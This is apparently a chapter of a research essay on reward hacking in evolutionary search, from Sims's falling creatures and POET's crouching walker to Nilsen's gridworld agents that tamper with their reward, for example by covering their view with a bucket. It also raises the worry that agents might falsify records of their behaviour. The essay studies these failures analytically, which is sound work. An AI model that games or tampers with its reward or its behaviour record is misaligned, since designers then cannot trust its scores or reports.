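Novelty also isn't valuable in every kind of search. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied evolutionary searches in which language models propose new candidates, and found that the novelty of a model's proposals did not significantly predict how well its search did. The study measured novelty but did not select for it, so it did not directly test novelty search.

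### Combining score and novelty

A common way to escape deceptive local optima is to reward both novelty and fitness, as *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) still does. *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) shows that the obvious ways of combining the two can discard stepping stones.

Their example has four candidates, whose behaviour is a single number, and one of them has to go:

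| Candidate | Behaviour | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 10 | 11 |
| $x_2$ | 11 | 10 |
| $x_3$ | 21 | 0 |

If an algorithm adds normalised fitness and novelty (with $k = 2$), it deletes $x_2$, which is sensible because $x_1$ is almost the same and slightly better. But if $x_3$ moves from 21 to 22, the algorithm instead deletes $x_0$, the only candidate at its end of the range. Each novelty score depends on the rest of the population, so a tiny change at one end of the range can remove a possible stepping stone at the other.

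Meyerson and Miikkulainen avoid this by comparing candidates in pairs. Candidate $x$ dominates candidate $y$ if

$$f(x) - f(y) - d(b(x), b(y)) \ge 0$$

where $f$ is fitness, $b$ is behaviour and $d$ is the distance between two behaviours. In other words, a candidate can push out another only if its lead in fitness is at least as large as the difference in behaviour. What happens to a third candidate has no effect on the comparison.

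In the invented maze, robot A leads robot E by 96.6 points of fitness, but they finished 100 units apart, so A does not dominate E. None of the other three robots does either, so E, which is on the true route, survives. A does dominate B, which finished nearby with lower fitness. E's survival depends on how much a unit of distance counts. If each unit counted half as much, the distance would offset only 50 points of A's lead, and A would dominate E. The designer has to set this weight or find a rule for setting it.

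Meyerson and Miikkulainen built an algorithm on this principle that selects half the population by domination and half by novelty alone. One of their test problems contains a trap much like the dead end. From a starting point worth 1, three paths lead to tips worth 2, 2 and 3. Combining candidates from the two poorer tips can produce one at the next stage, worth 4, so a population that converges on the best tip loses the candidates it needs to advance. Later stages repeat this pattern with larger rewards. Over ten runs, the best fitness averaged 2.55 with selection by fitness, 6.49 with novelty search and 22.41 with the new algorithm.

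Stretching one dimension of the behaviour space a hundredfold lowered the new algorithm's average to 9.57, about the same as novelty search, although a version that adjusted the weight during the run reached 15.68. All the test problems were artificial landscapes with stepping stones built in, so the results show that the algorithm can use stepping stones where they exist, but give little evidence of how often real tasks have them. Quality-diversity algorithms pursue the same aim by keeping many kinds of behaviour and improving each separately.

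### When the shortcut outscores the goal

A dead end scores lower than the intended behaviour. In the invented maze, it earns 280 and reaching the goal earns 300, so once search gets one robot to the goal, selection by score favours the right behaviour. A reward hack may score higher than the intended behaviour, and then selection favours the hack even after search has found the intended behaviour.

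Suppose a fault in the scoring gave robot A 450 points. A robot at the goal would be 150 points behind A and only 20 units away, so A would dominate it unless each unit of distance counted for more than 7.5 points. Pure novelty search ignores the score, so it could still find the goal, but the designer would need another way to recognise the right robot. In the maze, the designer can easily check whether a robot has finished within five units of the goal. For many tasks, the designer has no such check and must rely on the faulty score.

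## Simulated creatures that settle for an easy way of moving

Walking is harder to define than reaching a goal in a maze, so designers who want a simulated body to walk usually reward it for speed or distance. But a body can cover ground in many ways without walking.

### Creatures that fell over

In 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims presented virtual creatures whose bodies and controllers evolved together. Each creature was made of connected blocks, and a small neural network produced forces at its joints. To get creatures that moved on land, Sims rewarded them for their average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts of such experiments, reports that his early creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies that fell over, rather than limbs or snake-like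 movements, and that some somersaulted to travel farther.

Height was easy to find because each bit of extra height raises the score without the controller having to do anything. If a rigid column tips over without its foot slipping, its centre of mass moves sideways by half the column's height. For a column 4 metres tall, that is 2 metres, or an average of 0.2 metres per second over ten seconds. A column 5 metres tall averages 0.25. By contrast, a leg adds little to the score until its shape, its joint and the timing of its forces roughly fit together.

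Sims still measured speed, but he first let each creature collapse, with no friction and no forces at the joints, until its centre of mass stopped sinking. Movement counted only after that, so being tall no longer raised a creature's score by itself. The creatures that evolved under this rule crawled, hopped, pulled themselves along like inchworms or walked with lizard-like gaits. Many just shuffled, or rocked forward by wagging a limb in the air. These also met his standard, because he used "walking" for any way of moving over land.

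Falling clearly meets two of the four conditions for a blocking shortcut. It appeared before walking did, and fallers and crawlers competed for the same places among the survivors, since Sims typically kept 300 creatures per run and let the best fifth survive. Falling very probably also scored higher than a partly evolved leg. It is less clear whether it ruled out the intermediate steps. A tall rigid body has few joints to push with, and a shorter, more flexible one would have scored lower at first. But a fallen creature still had most of its ten seconds left and could, in principle, have used them to crawl.

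The settling period comes close to the best test of whether a shortcut blocks the way to a skill, because Sims made the shortcut unrewarding and the same kind of search then produced the skill. The evidence is still anecdotal, since there are no counts of runs with and without the settling period, and walking might have appeared among the tall creatures eventually. Sims also had to repair his physics simulator. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that accumulated numerical errors propelled them through the water. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. Useful ways of moving evolved after several repairs, and the accounts don't separate the effects of each.

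### One patch after another

Lehman describes repeated patching as the usual remedy for reward hacking in evolutionary computation. When an intuitive fitness function produces an undesirable result, the experimenter changes the function, and search may then find a different exploit that needs another patch. Researchers often leave this out of their papers because it happens while they are still setting up an experiment, so Lehman suspects that the field underestimates reward hacking. These omissions also make it hard to find out how often a patch leads to the intended skill rather than another shortcut.

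Peter Krcah had more trouble than Sims when he tried to evolve jumping creatures, a case Lehman and colleagues also describe. He first rewarded creatures for the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground, but occasionally also tall towers that scored well by standing still. Krcah then rewarded the height reached by the block that had started out lowest, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing. Some of the next creatures were again extremely tall, with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and their scores were nearly ten times as high. They kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air as the body turned over.

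Sims's patch removed the energy that a tall creature has at the start, but Krcah's changed only the measurement. That energy was still available, which may be why the second exploit resembled the first so closely. The second exploit also scored far higher than real jumping. If offspring were proportional to score, a jumper competing with creatures that score ten times as much would have a 90% disadvantage, worse than most of the handicaps in the five-step calculation. Evolution could clearly produce jumpers, however, since most of the creatures described from the first set of experiments jumped. It is unclear from the account whether jumpers died out in the runs with falling poles or never appeared.

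Experience with one exploit can help a designer anticipate the next. In a later experiment, Sims had pairs of creatures compete for control of a cube, and a tall creature could have won by falling onto it. He again let the creatures settle before each contest, and he made taller creatures start farther from the cube.

In a simulation, a bad fitness function mostly wastes the experimenter's time. Lehman points out that fixing the function by trial and error is much less suitable when robots evolve in the real world, where a bad one can cause damage before anyone corrects it.

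### Separate places for every combination of tasks

Sims did not want his creatures to fall at all, whereas the designer in Huizinga and Clune's thought experiment wants both running and jumping. They call their algorithm, with its separate bin for each combination of tasks, the Combinatorial Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm (CMOEA). In each generation, it does the following:

1. It picks parents at random from all the bins.
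2. It gives each parent one child, which is a copy with random changes.
3. It puts a copy of every child into every bin.
4. It cuts each bin back to its fixed size, comparing candidates only on that bin's tasks.

In a bin for several tasks, a robot's performance is the average or the product of its scores on those tasks. With the product, a robot can't make up for a zero on one task by excelling at another. The algorithm also favours robots that behave differently from the others in the same bin, so that the bin doesn't fill up with near-copies.

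Here is an invented example with two robots and room for one robot in each bin:

| Robot | Running | Jumping | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Jumper | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

With only one bin, for both tasks together, the runner would take it and the jumper would disappear. With three bins, the runner holds the running bin and the combined bin, and the jumper holds the jumping bin. Suppose a descendant of the jumper later reaches 0.5 on both tasks. The product of its scores is 0.25, so it replaces the runner in the combined bin. Nobody had to know in advance that jumping would be the better starting point.

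Huizinga and Clune tested CMOEA on a simulated six-legged robot with six tasks: walking forward, walking backward, turning left, turning right, jumping and crouching. An input to the robot specifies which task to perform. CMOEA kept a bin of 100 robots for each of the 63 combinations of tasks, for a population of 6,300. The competing algorithms had the same population size and also produced 1,000 new robots per generation. The researchers ran each algorithm 30 times.

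The main competitor was NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm for problems with several goals. It keeps all its candidates in one population and prefers those that no other candidate beats on one task while at least matching them on the rest. A robot that jumps better than all the others therefore survives even if it runs badly. With many tasks, though, almost every robot is unbeaten in this sense, so selection becomes much weaker. Huizinga and Clune improved NSGA-II considerably by adding overall performance on all six tasks as a seventh goal. They made the same change to two other algorithms, NSGA-III and ε-lexicase selection.

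CMOEA did significantly better than every competitor for about the first 5,000 generations. After that, CMOEA and the improved NSGA-II no longer differed significantly, while the other algorithms remained significantly behind. The scores are small because each is a product of six numbers between 0 and 1. Robots above 0.001 generally had some basic competence at all six tasks, and robots below 0.0003 did not. For a robot equally good at all six, these two thresholds correspond to about 0.32 and 0.26 per task.

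The most informative comparison is with a version of CMOEA that had a single bin for all six tasks, with room for all 6,300 robots. This version did significantly worse than both CMOEA and the improved NSGA-II, which suggests that a large population and a preference for unusual behaviour aren't enough to preserve stepping stones. However, the single bin made all robots compete for the same places and also removed the reward for being good at only some of the tasks, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes.

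NSGA-II succeeded late, which is evidence that strictly separate bins aren't necessary. Both successful algorithms let a specialist survive because it is good at its speciality, and both also reward progress on all the tasks together. Separate bins seem to lead to success faster.

Two of the four conditions are assumptions of the running and jumping story, namely that running comes first and that it earns more reward than average jumping. The condition about shared places holds in an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, but CMOEA is designed to prevent it. The remaining condition is doubtful, because running doesn't prevent a robot from also being able to jump. Huizinga and Clune's experiment doesn't test their assumption that jumping must come first, so it is better evidence for keeping specialists in general than for this particular story about runners.

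CMOEA also requires the designer to name the useful tasks, but not their order, and the number of bins doubles with each added task. A full set for a maze problem with 100 tasks would have about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$ bins. Huizinga and Clune instead kept one bin for each task, one for all tasks together and a random selection of the rest. They argue that search needs many stepping stones but not every possible one.

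### A walker that never stood up

POET needs no list of tasks, because it invents its own obstacle courses. Its walkers' reward at each time step is

$$130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque}$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance moved forward, $\Delta\text{angle}$ the change in the tilt of the body and torque the force applied by the motors. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

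POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and its loop has three parts:

- **Generate.** At intervals, POET makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones whose walkers already score at least 200. It tries out a copy of the parent course's walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the walker scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither hopeless nor trivial. Among these it gives priority to courses that differ from earlier ones. Once there are more than 20 active courses, the oldest drop out.
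- **Optimise.** Each walker trains on its own course. POET makes 512 slightly different versions of the walker's neural network, tests them all and shifts the network towards the versions that did well.
- **Transfer.** At intervals, POET tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

The optimisation step explains how a walker can get stuck. In simplified form, it changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

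$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

where $n = 512$, each $\epsilon_i$ is a random change, $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes, $E$ is the score and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The step uses only versions close to the current walker. If they all do worse than the current one, training has no way of knowing that a quite different gait would do better.

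In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a new course with small stumps and placed a copy of this walker on it. The copy could move forward, but its crouching posture often made it stumble. After several hundred iterations of training, it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred the upright walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. It kept improving there, and its new gait was faster and used less energy.

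Wang and colleagues trained each gait for 3,000 iterations, after which the crouching gait scored 309 and the upright gait 349. Both scores are well above the 230 points that count as success, so a designer who checked only whether the course was solved would not have noticed the problem. When they turned transfers off and trained the crouching walker on the flat course for 3,000 iterations, its gait did not change substantially.

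Crouching fits the four conditions well. It came first, and it almost certainly earned more reward than a wobbly attempt to stand, since a fall loses 100 points. A walker can't crouch and stand at the same time, and each course can keep only one walker. The stumps made crouching less rewarding without changing the reward formula, and training then produced the upright gait.

Moving the upright walker back to the flat course worked only because standing scored higher there than crouching. If crouching had scored 400, the upright walker could still have evolved among the stumps, but POET would not have replaced the crouching walker with it. Transfers can therefore help search escape a shortcut that scores lower than the intended behaviour, but they don't correct a reward function that scores the shortcut higher.

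This is one example, which Wang and colleagues picked because it was interesting. Some of the later improvement may also come from a wider search rather than from the new posture. The random changes in the optimisation step shrink during training, to about a third of their original size after 1,175 steps, but POET resets them to full size whenever a walker accepts a transfer.

### Courses that stop a walker in its tracks

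On difficult courses, the shortcut was to stop moving. Wang and colleagues took five hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each one with the same optimisation method, making five attempts per course of up to 16,000 steps each. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below 230. In the examples they describe, walkers went forward until they met a serious obstacle and then stopped. One put a foot down into a wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

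The 100-point penalty for falling makes standing still a sensible response to the score. Suppose the walker gains another 20 points if it clears the next gap and falls if it doesn't. A jump that succeeds half the time then changes the score by an average of $0.5 \times 20 - 0.5 \times 100 = -40$ points. The walker has to succeed more than 83% of the time before jumping scores better on average than standing still, so the less reliable jumps it would have to learn first lower its score.

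Freezing therefore meets all four conditions, at least on courses where the first obstacle is already hard. The optimisation method can teach walking, since it had earlier succeeded on a standard course with similar but much easier obstacles. The evidence lacks a run on the same hard courses without the penalty for falling. If walkers learned to jump in such a run, the penalty would be the cause of the freezing, but if they didn't, the obstacles may just be too hard to learn from scratch.

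Wang and colleagues also took a sample of POET's courses and trained a walker for each target course with a fixed curriculum that grew harder in small steps. Training started on flat ground, and whenever the walker reached 200 points, each kind of obstacle either stayed the same or grew by one step towards its level in the target course. The walker got as many optimisation steps as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the same target.

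They grouped the targets by how many of three criteria each met: stumps at least 1.2 times as high as on the standard course, gaps at least twice as wide and ground at least 4.5 times as rough. The curriculum often reached targets that met only one criterion. It failed to match POET on targets that met two or three, and on average it ended up farther from harder targets.

This comparison favours POET in that all the targets were courses it had already solved, and it isn't guaranteed to solve a course that somebody else has chosen. The budget also left out POET's training on courses that contributed nothing to the target, although there was no way to know beforehand which these would be. The result shows that gradually increasing the difficulty is not always enough, even when every step looks like a smaller version of the goal. Freezing may not have been the reason, since a walker can fail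 to progress along a curriculum in other ways.

Wang and colleagues also ran the whole of POET three more times without transfers. These runs solved no course that met all three criteria, whereas the runs with transfers solved several. In the runs with transfers, POET considered replacing a walker about 19,000 times per run, and a walker from another course replaced the current one in about half of these cases. These results are strong evidence that transfers matter, but slightly weaker evidence that the transferred skills are the reason, because without transfers the walkers also lost the frequent returns to a wider search.

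### Transfers between the levels of a game

Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, re-examined the assumption that transfers are necessary. They studied PINSKY, a system that applies POET's loop to a simple video game in which an agent has to take a key to a door while monsters chase it. PINSKY generates new levels, and in most runs it discarded those that an agent acting at random could win and those that a planning program could not.

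Dharna and colleagues asked whether agents move mainly between similar levels or pick up skills on quite different ones. They described each level by six numbers, such as how many monsters it has and how far the agent must walk to the key, and grouped similar levels together. Most transfers were within a group, with 66% in one run, for example. This could mean that agents mostly make small moves between near-identical levels and unusual stepping stones contribute little.

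Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the rarer transfers between groups were integral to PINSKY's success. They base this on a percentage that links solved levels to transfers from another group and ranges from 31% to 75% across the eight runs. They define it in one place as the chance that a level was solved, given that an agent from another group had moved in, and in another as the share of solved levels that had such a transfer. Neither percentage would show that a level would have remained unsolved without the transfer. A level that stays in the population longer has more time both to receive an agent from another group and to be solved. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of transfers more directly by doing runs without them, but none of these eight runs repeated that test.

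The study has better evidence of a shortcut in the game's original reward. An agent got one point for picking up the key, one for opening the door and one for each monster it killed. On a level with three monsters, it could earn three points by killing them all and only two by fetching the key and leaving. In preliminary tests, agents concentrated on killing monsters instead of winning. The researchers therefore tried a different reward, in which an agent that won after $t$ steps got $1 - t/500$ and one that died got $-1 + t/500$. Killing monsters no longer earned points directly.

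| Type of level | Solved with original reward | Solved with new reward |
|---|---|---|
| One door | 62% | 83% and 90% |
| Several doors | 13% and 8% | 29% |

These differences are rough because each percentage comes from one run, and each run generated its own levels. They are still consistent with the condition that a shortcut blocks the intended skill only if it leaves no further reward for the intermediate steps. An agent that has killed every monster can still earn a point for fetching the key and another for opening the door. The shortcut distracted agents from winning but did not prevent it, and even with the original reward they solved more than half of the levels with one door.

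PINSKY also solved more levels under the new reward, even though transfers were significantly less common. On levels with one door, the figure for transfers between groups fell from 74% to about 40%. One reason is that only a faster winner could now replace an agent that had already won a level. Dharna and colleagues also point out that many transfers under the original reward were no improvement. An agent that killed two monsters could replace one that killed only one, even if it was no closer to winning. When that happens, giving each level its own agent offers little protection against the shortcut, because transfers can carry it from one level to the next.

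## Gridworld agents that can tamper with their own reward

In the key-and-door game, killing monsters earned more than the designers intended, but the game still counted the points correctly. Some agents can also engage in reward tampering, a form of reward hacking in which the agent changes the process that computes its reward or the information that process receives.

In *Reward Tampering and Evolutionary Computation*, Nilsen (2021) treats reward-function tampering and reward-input tampering as separate problems. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns events into reward. Nilsen compares this to an old experiment in which rats with electrodes in their brains found the button that produced pleasure and became addicted to pressing it instead of doing their task. In reward-input tampering, the rule stays the same but the agent feeds it false information, for example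 by disturbing a camera image so that an image classifier mistakes one object for another.

Nilsen tested whether evolutionary algorithms can produce agents that do the intended task when tampering earns more reward. The experiments used two small gridworlds, one where tampering is harder to learn than the task and one where it is easier. If shortcuts block skills mainly when search finds the shortcut first, evolution should fail to produce agents that do the task much more often in the second world.

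### Visible reward and hidden score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of using such worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A gridworld is a board of cells, here at most 10 by 10. The agent occupies one cell and moves up, down, left or right at each step, but stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Each world has two scores. The learning algorithm is designed to increase the first, the visible reward. The second, which Nilsen calls the safety score, measures what the designer wants, including safety. Neither the agent nor the algorithm receives it. If an agent's reward and safety score are equal, it earned all its reward in the intended way.

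In the first world, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent can push one diamond and three rocks around the board. There is also a goal area and a pair of switches. The reward and the safety score at step $t$ are

$$F_t = \Theta_D D_t + \Theta_R R_t \qquad S_t = D_t - R_t$$

where $D_t$ and $R_t$ are the numbers of diamonds and rocks in the goal area. At the start $\Theta_D = 1$ and $\Theta_R = -1$, so the two scores are the same. Stepping on the diamond switch reverses the sign of $\Theta_D$, and stepping on the rock switch reverses the sign of $\Theta_R$.

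| In the goal area | Rock switch | Reward per step | Safety score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | not used | 1 | 1 |
| Diamond and one rock | not used | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond and one rock | used | 2 | 0 |
| Diamond and three rocks | used | 4 | −2 |

An agent gets the highest possible safety score, 93, by pushing the diamond straight into the goal area and leaving everything else alone. To get the highest possible reward, 300, it has to visit the rock switch first and then push all four objects into the goal area.

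In this world, the intended behaviour is a stepping stone to tampering. An agent that delivers the diamond can double its reward per step by also using the rock switch and pushing in one rock. But using the switch earns nothing by itself, and pushing in a rock without using the switch loses a point per step. Search should therefore usually find the safe solution first.

In the second world, Tomato Watering, the agent waters plants by walking over them. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, so the agent has to keep going back. It earns 0.02 points per step for each plant that looks watered. When the agent stands on the one tile with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and makes all the plants look watered. The agent gets the highest possible reward, 54.19, by walking straight to the bucket and staying there. By contrast, Nilsen says that reinforcement-learning agents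 trained on the safety score itself typically get a safety score of about 15.

An agent that stands in the bucket still gets a safety score above zero, because some plants start out watered. With a 3% chance of drying at each step, such a plant stays watered for an average of about 31 of the 100 steps, which adds 0.6 points. If eight plants start out watered, an agent that never waters anything gets about 5 points. The meaningful range is therefore closer to 5 to 15 than to 0 to 15.

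Leike and colleagues introduced Tomato Watering and trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms on it, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. They ran each algorithm 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both algorithms learned to earn a high reward by altering what they observed, and their hidden scores were low. Leike and colleagues point out that this was expected, because neither algorithm has any mechanism for avoiding such tampering. We can also learn little about stepping stones from this result, because standing in the bucket earns the most visible reward, so a successful algorithm would end up there even if it had already learned to water.

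### Four ways to choose the survivors

Nilsen evolved neural networks to control the agents. All four algorithms used the same kinds of mutation and recombination, and differed mainly in which agents they kept.

NEAT, the algorithm from the maze experiments, selects agents by their reward. To keep one group of similar networks from taking over, it divides each network's reward by the size of its group.

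Novelty search works as it did in the mazes and ignores the reward.

Novelty search with local competition also uses the reward, but only to compare agents that behave similarly. A new agent survives if its novelty exceeds a threshold or if it earns more than its nearest neighbours. A tampering agent that earns three times as much as a safe one therefore does not compete directly with it if the two behave differently enough.

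MAP-Elites divides the range of possible behaviours into fixed cells and keeps one agent per cell:

1. It generates random agents, runs each one, and places it in the cell that matches its behaviour. If two agents belong in the same cell, it keeps the one with the higher reward.
2. It picks an agent from a random occupied cell and makes a changed copy, sometimes by combining it with another agent.
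3. It runs the new agent and records its reward and behaviour.
4. If the matching cell is empty, the new agent goes in. If the cell is occupied, the new agent replaces the occupant only if it earned more reward.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out.

The last two algorithms are quality-diversity algorithms. Like Huizinga and Clune's method, MAP-Elites keeps separate places for different candidates, but its cells represent ways of behaving instead of combinations of tasks. Each agent belongs to exactly one cell. MAP-Elites also fills empty cells only by chance, when a new agent lands in one.

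Nilsen ran each algorithm ten times per setting, evaluating a million agents per run, and describes this as the same budget that Leike and colleagues used. But Leike and colleagues counted a million single steps, which is about 10,000 full episodes. Evolution therefore had about a hundred times as much experience, so the results don't fairly compare evolution with reinforcement learning.

### What counts as a different behaviour

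The three algorithms that look for diversity need a behaviour characterisation, and Nilsen tried two kinds in each world. The task-specific kind in Rocks and Diamonds consists of the final positions of the diamond and the three rocks. Each object can end up on any of 30 squares, which gives $30^4 = 810{,}000$ arrangements, and MAP-Elites sorted these into 10,000 cells. In Tomato Watering, the task-specific kind consists of the number of plants the agent watered and the number of different positions it visited, and MAP-Elites used 3,600 cells.

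The generic kind uses no knowledge of the task. For both versions of novelty search, it consists of the full list of the agent's 100 actions, which allows $4^{100}$ behaviours. MAP-Elites can't keep cells for that many, so Nilsen gave it only the number of times the agent moved in each direction, again with 10,000 cells. Since the four numbers must add up to 100, only about 800 of those cells can contain an agent.

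The task-specific measurements protect safe agents much better in Rocks and Diamonds than in Tomato Watering. An agent that has delivered the diamond and left the rocks outside the goal area can't gain from tampering unless it also changes that arrangement. The rock switch has no effect while the goal area contains no rocks, and the diamond switch makes the reward negative. The safe agent should therefore normally have the highest reward in the cell for that arrangement.

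In Tomato Watering, MAP-Elites can replace a safe agent with one that tampers with its reward. Suppose two agents each water 20 plants and visit 12 positions. The safe agent waters throughout the episode and earns 0.13 points per step, so its reward and safety score are both 13. The other agent earns 7.8 points at the same rate by watering for 60 steps, then stands in the bucket for 40 steps at 0.54 points each. Its reward is about 29.5, but its safety score is about 10.8 because the plants dry out. MAP-Elites puts both agents in the same cell and keeps the second because its reward is higher. A safe agent is protected only if it waters so many plants that a competitor in the same cell has no time left for the bucket.

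### When the safe behaviour is easier

In Rocks and Diamonds, NEAT found relatively safe agents that got at least part of the way to the intended behaviour, but it didn't keep them. The best safety score in its population, averaged over the ten runs, started at a decent level and fell to 0, while the best reward rose. The average safety score fell to about −50. Nilsen concludes that agents with more reward replaced the safer ones.

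The table gives the median, over ten runs, of the best safety score in the final population for the other three algorithms.

| Algorithm | Task-specific measurements | Generic measurements | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 93 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| Novelty search with local competition | 93 | 93 | 0.17 |
| MAP-Elites | 93 | 93 | 0.17 |

The p-values come from Mann-Whitney tests, which compare the ranks of the runs. Nilsen corrected them for the number of tests and counted values below 0.01 as significant. Nilsen reports no tests of one algorithm against another, although the gap between 0 for NEAT and 93 for the others is hard to explain by chance.

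With task-specific measurements, both quality-diversity algorithms had a perfectly safe agent in all ten runs, although most of their agents were not safe. Average reward rose and average safety fell throughout the runs, so tampering spread while a few safe agents survived in their own niches. Novelty search also reached 93, but some of its runs temporarily lost the safe solution between 600,000 and 800,000 evaluations.

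Novelty search failed with generic measurements. Some runs found safe agents between 200,000 and 400,000 evaluations but did not keep them. There are so many possible lists of actions that almost any aimless agent counts as new, and novelty search does not otherwise favor agents that deliver the diamond.

The quality-diversity algorithms did much better with the same measurements, though probably not quite as well as with the task-specific ones. Nilsen reports a test statistic of 40 for both algorithms. The statistic counts half a point for every tied pair of runs, and all ten task-specific runs had reached the maximum of 93, so a value of 40 means that eight of each algorithm's ten generic runs also ended at 93. The best safety scores declined as these runs went on, which suggests that the unsuccessful runs had found the safe solution and lost it. The difference between ten and eight successes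 could easily be due to chance, but ten runs are too few to show that the two kinds of measurement work equally well.

A larger share of the population was safe with generic measurements than with task-specific ones. For MAP-Elites, Nilsen attributes this to the layout of the cells. The task-specific version has to fill cells for many different arrangements, including many with rocks in the goal area, and has few cells for the intended one. In the generic version, agents can reach the intended arrangement with different numbers of moves in each direction, so safe agents can occupy many cells.

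### When tampering is easier

In Tomato Watering, every algorithm that used the reward found the behaviour with the highest reward within the first 100 of its million evaluations. NEAT never produced an agent with a high safety score. The diversity-seeking algorithms achieved higher safety scores than NEAT, but none reached the best safety scores reliably.

| Algorithm | Task-specific measurements | Generic measurements | Adjusted p-value |
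|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 11.22 | 8.94 | 0.0003 |
| Novelty search with local competition | 13.17 | 8.32 | 0.0003 |
| MAP-Elites | 13.49 | 11.70 | 0.0013 |

In all three comparisons, the best agent from every run with task-specific measurements outperformed the best agent from every run with generic ones (test statistic 0). Novelty search with local competition and generic measurements did worst, as all its agents in all ten runs ended up tampering, with an average reward near the maximum of 54. MAP-Elites with generic measurements had an average reward of almost 30, so it kept at least some agents out of the bucket for part of the time.

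Nilsen attributes the failure of the generic measurements to agents that choose different actions but end up doing the same thing. For example, if the bucket tile has walls on two sides, one agent can stay there by pushing against the first wall and another by pushing against the second. Their lists of actions differ at nearly every step, so the algorithm treats them as very different and keeps both.

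The exact scores are somewhat unreliable because plants dry out at random. The best safety score in a population partly reflects luck, and a larger population has more chances of producing a lucky score. MAP-Elites can hold 3,600 agents with task-specific measurements but only about 800 with generic ones, which probably exaggerates the difference between 13.49 and 11.70. The same problem makes the small lead of MAP-Elites over novelty search with local competition unconvincing.

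### Did the bucket block the way to watering?

The best safety scores stopped improving fairly early in the Tomato Watering runs. Nilsen suggests that easy tampering "removes the need to evolve more intelligent agents", so that algorithms may miss stepping stones to skilful watering. In Rocks and Diamonds, tampering takes more skill than the intended task, so it would not hold evolution back in the same way.

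The thesis presents this as one possible reason, and I think we should treat it only as a possibility. Nilsen measured how early tampering appeared and how well the best agents watered, but did not track which partial watering skills appeared, how long they lasted, or whether later skills built on them.

For NEAT, the explanation is very plausible. Tampering came almost immediately, and an agent can't water plants while it stands in the bucket. Even an expert waterer with a reward of 15 would earn 72% less than an agent that goes straight to the bucket, and a beginner would earn even less. The first three conditions for a blocking shortcut therefore hold, and the fourth holds partly, as in the mazes. NEAT would also have discarded a good waterer if one had appeared, but the safety scores recorded during the runs were low throughout.

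The evidence is weaker for the other algorithms. Novelty search also stopped improving early, and its best agents were worse than those of the quality-diversity algorithms when all used task-specific measurements. But novelty search doesn't use the reward, so the bucket can't have given tampering agents a selective advantage in those runs. Something else must have limited watering, such as the difficulty of the task or the lack of any direct reward for doing it well, and it may have limited the quality-diversity algorithms too. Those algorithms also came fairly close to the score of about 15 that reinforcement learning can reach, so any block was at most partial.

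Comparing the two worlds doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in more than how easy tampering is. Delivering the diamond takes about seven moves on a board that always starts the same. Watering requires the agent to notice which plants have dried out and respond throughout the episode, so it might well be harder to evolve than delivering the diamond even in a world without a bucket.

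The most direct test would be to run the same algorithms in Tomato Watering with the bucket tile turned into ordinary floor, but Nilsen did not include this test. The closest comparison is with the reinforcement-learning agents trained on the safety score, which got no reward from the bucket and learned to water. However, they used a different learning method, and their reward was also based directly on the intended task.

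Another useful experiment would vary how hard the bucket is to reach while keeping the plants the same. If tampering keeps the agent from learning to water because the agent discovers it first, a bucket behind a long detour should do less harm than one near the start, even if both eventually give the same reward.

### Who picks the safe agent?

A safe agent in the population is useful only if someone can identify it. Nilsen could look up each agent's safety score after the run, but a designer who had such a score would normally use it as the reward. The agent with the highest visible reward would usually be one that tampers.

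In Rocks and Diamonds, the designer could directly choose the MAP-Elites cell where the diamond is in the goal area and the rocks are not. The designer needs to know what the right result looks like, but not how to achieve it. This works because the objects' positions are easy to check and tampering doesn't falsify them.

The designer can also rank the agents by reward and work down the list, watching each one and rejecting any that tamper. The safe agent in Rocks and Diamonds earns 93, so the designer first has to reject every agent that earns more. This is easy in a gridworld, because anyone can see whether an agent steps on a switch. But a designer who already knows about the switches could also remove them or penalise their use. The list is most useful when the search takes too much computation to repeat, or when the designer can recognise tampering on sight but could not have described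 it in advance.

Tomato Watering has a less obvious problem. The task-specific measurements include the number of plants the agent has actually watered, regardless of how many the bucket makes look watered. A designer who could count these plants reliably would probably do better to reward the count than to sort agents by it. Nilsen acknowledges that this measurement may be unrealistically specific to the task. The better results with task-specific measurements therefore depend partly on information that tampering is supposed to make unavailable.

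If the count came from the agent's own camera, the bucket could falsify the behaviour measurements along with the reward. Nilsen similarly worries that future systems might tamper with the record of their behaviour. An agent could then do whatever earned the most reward and still register as new. Diversity protects safe agents only as long as the behaviour measurements are harder to corrupt than the reward.

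### Language models in the same worlds

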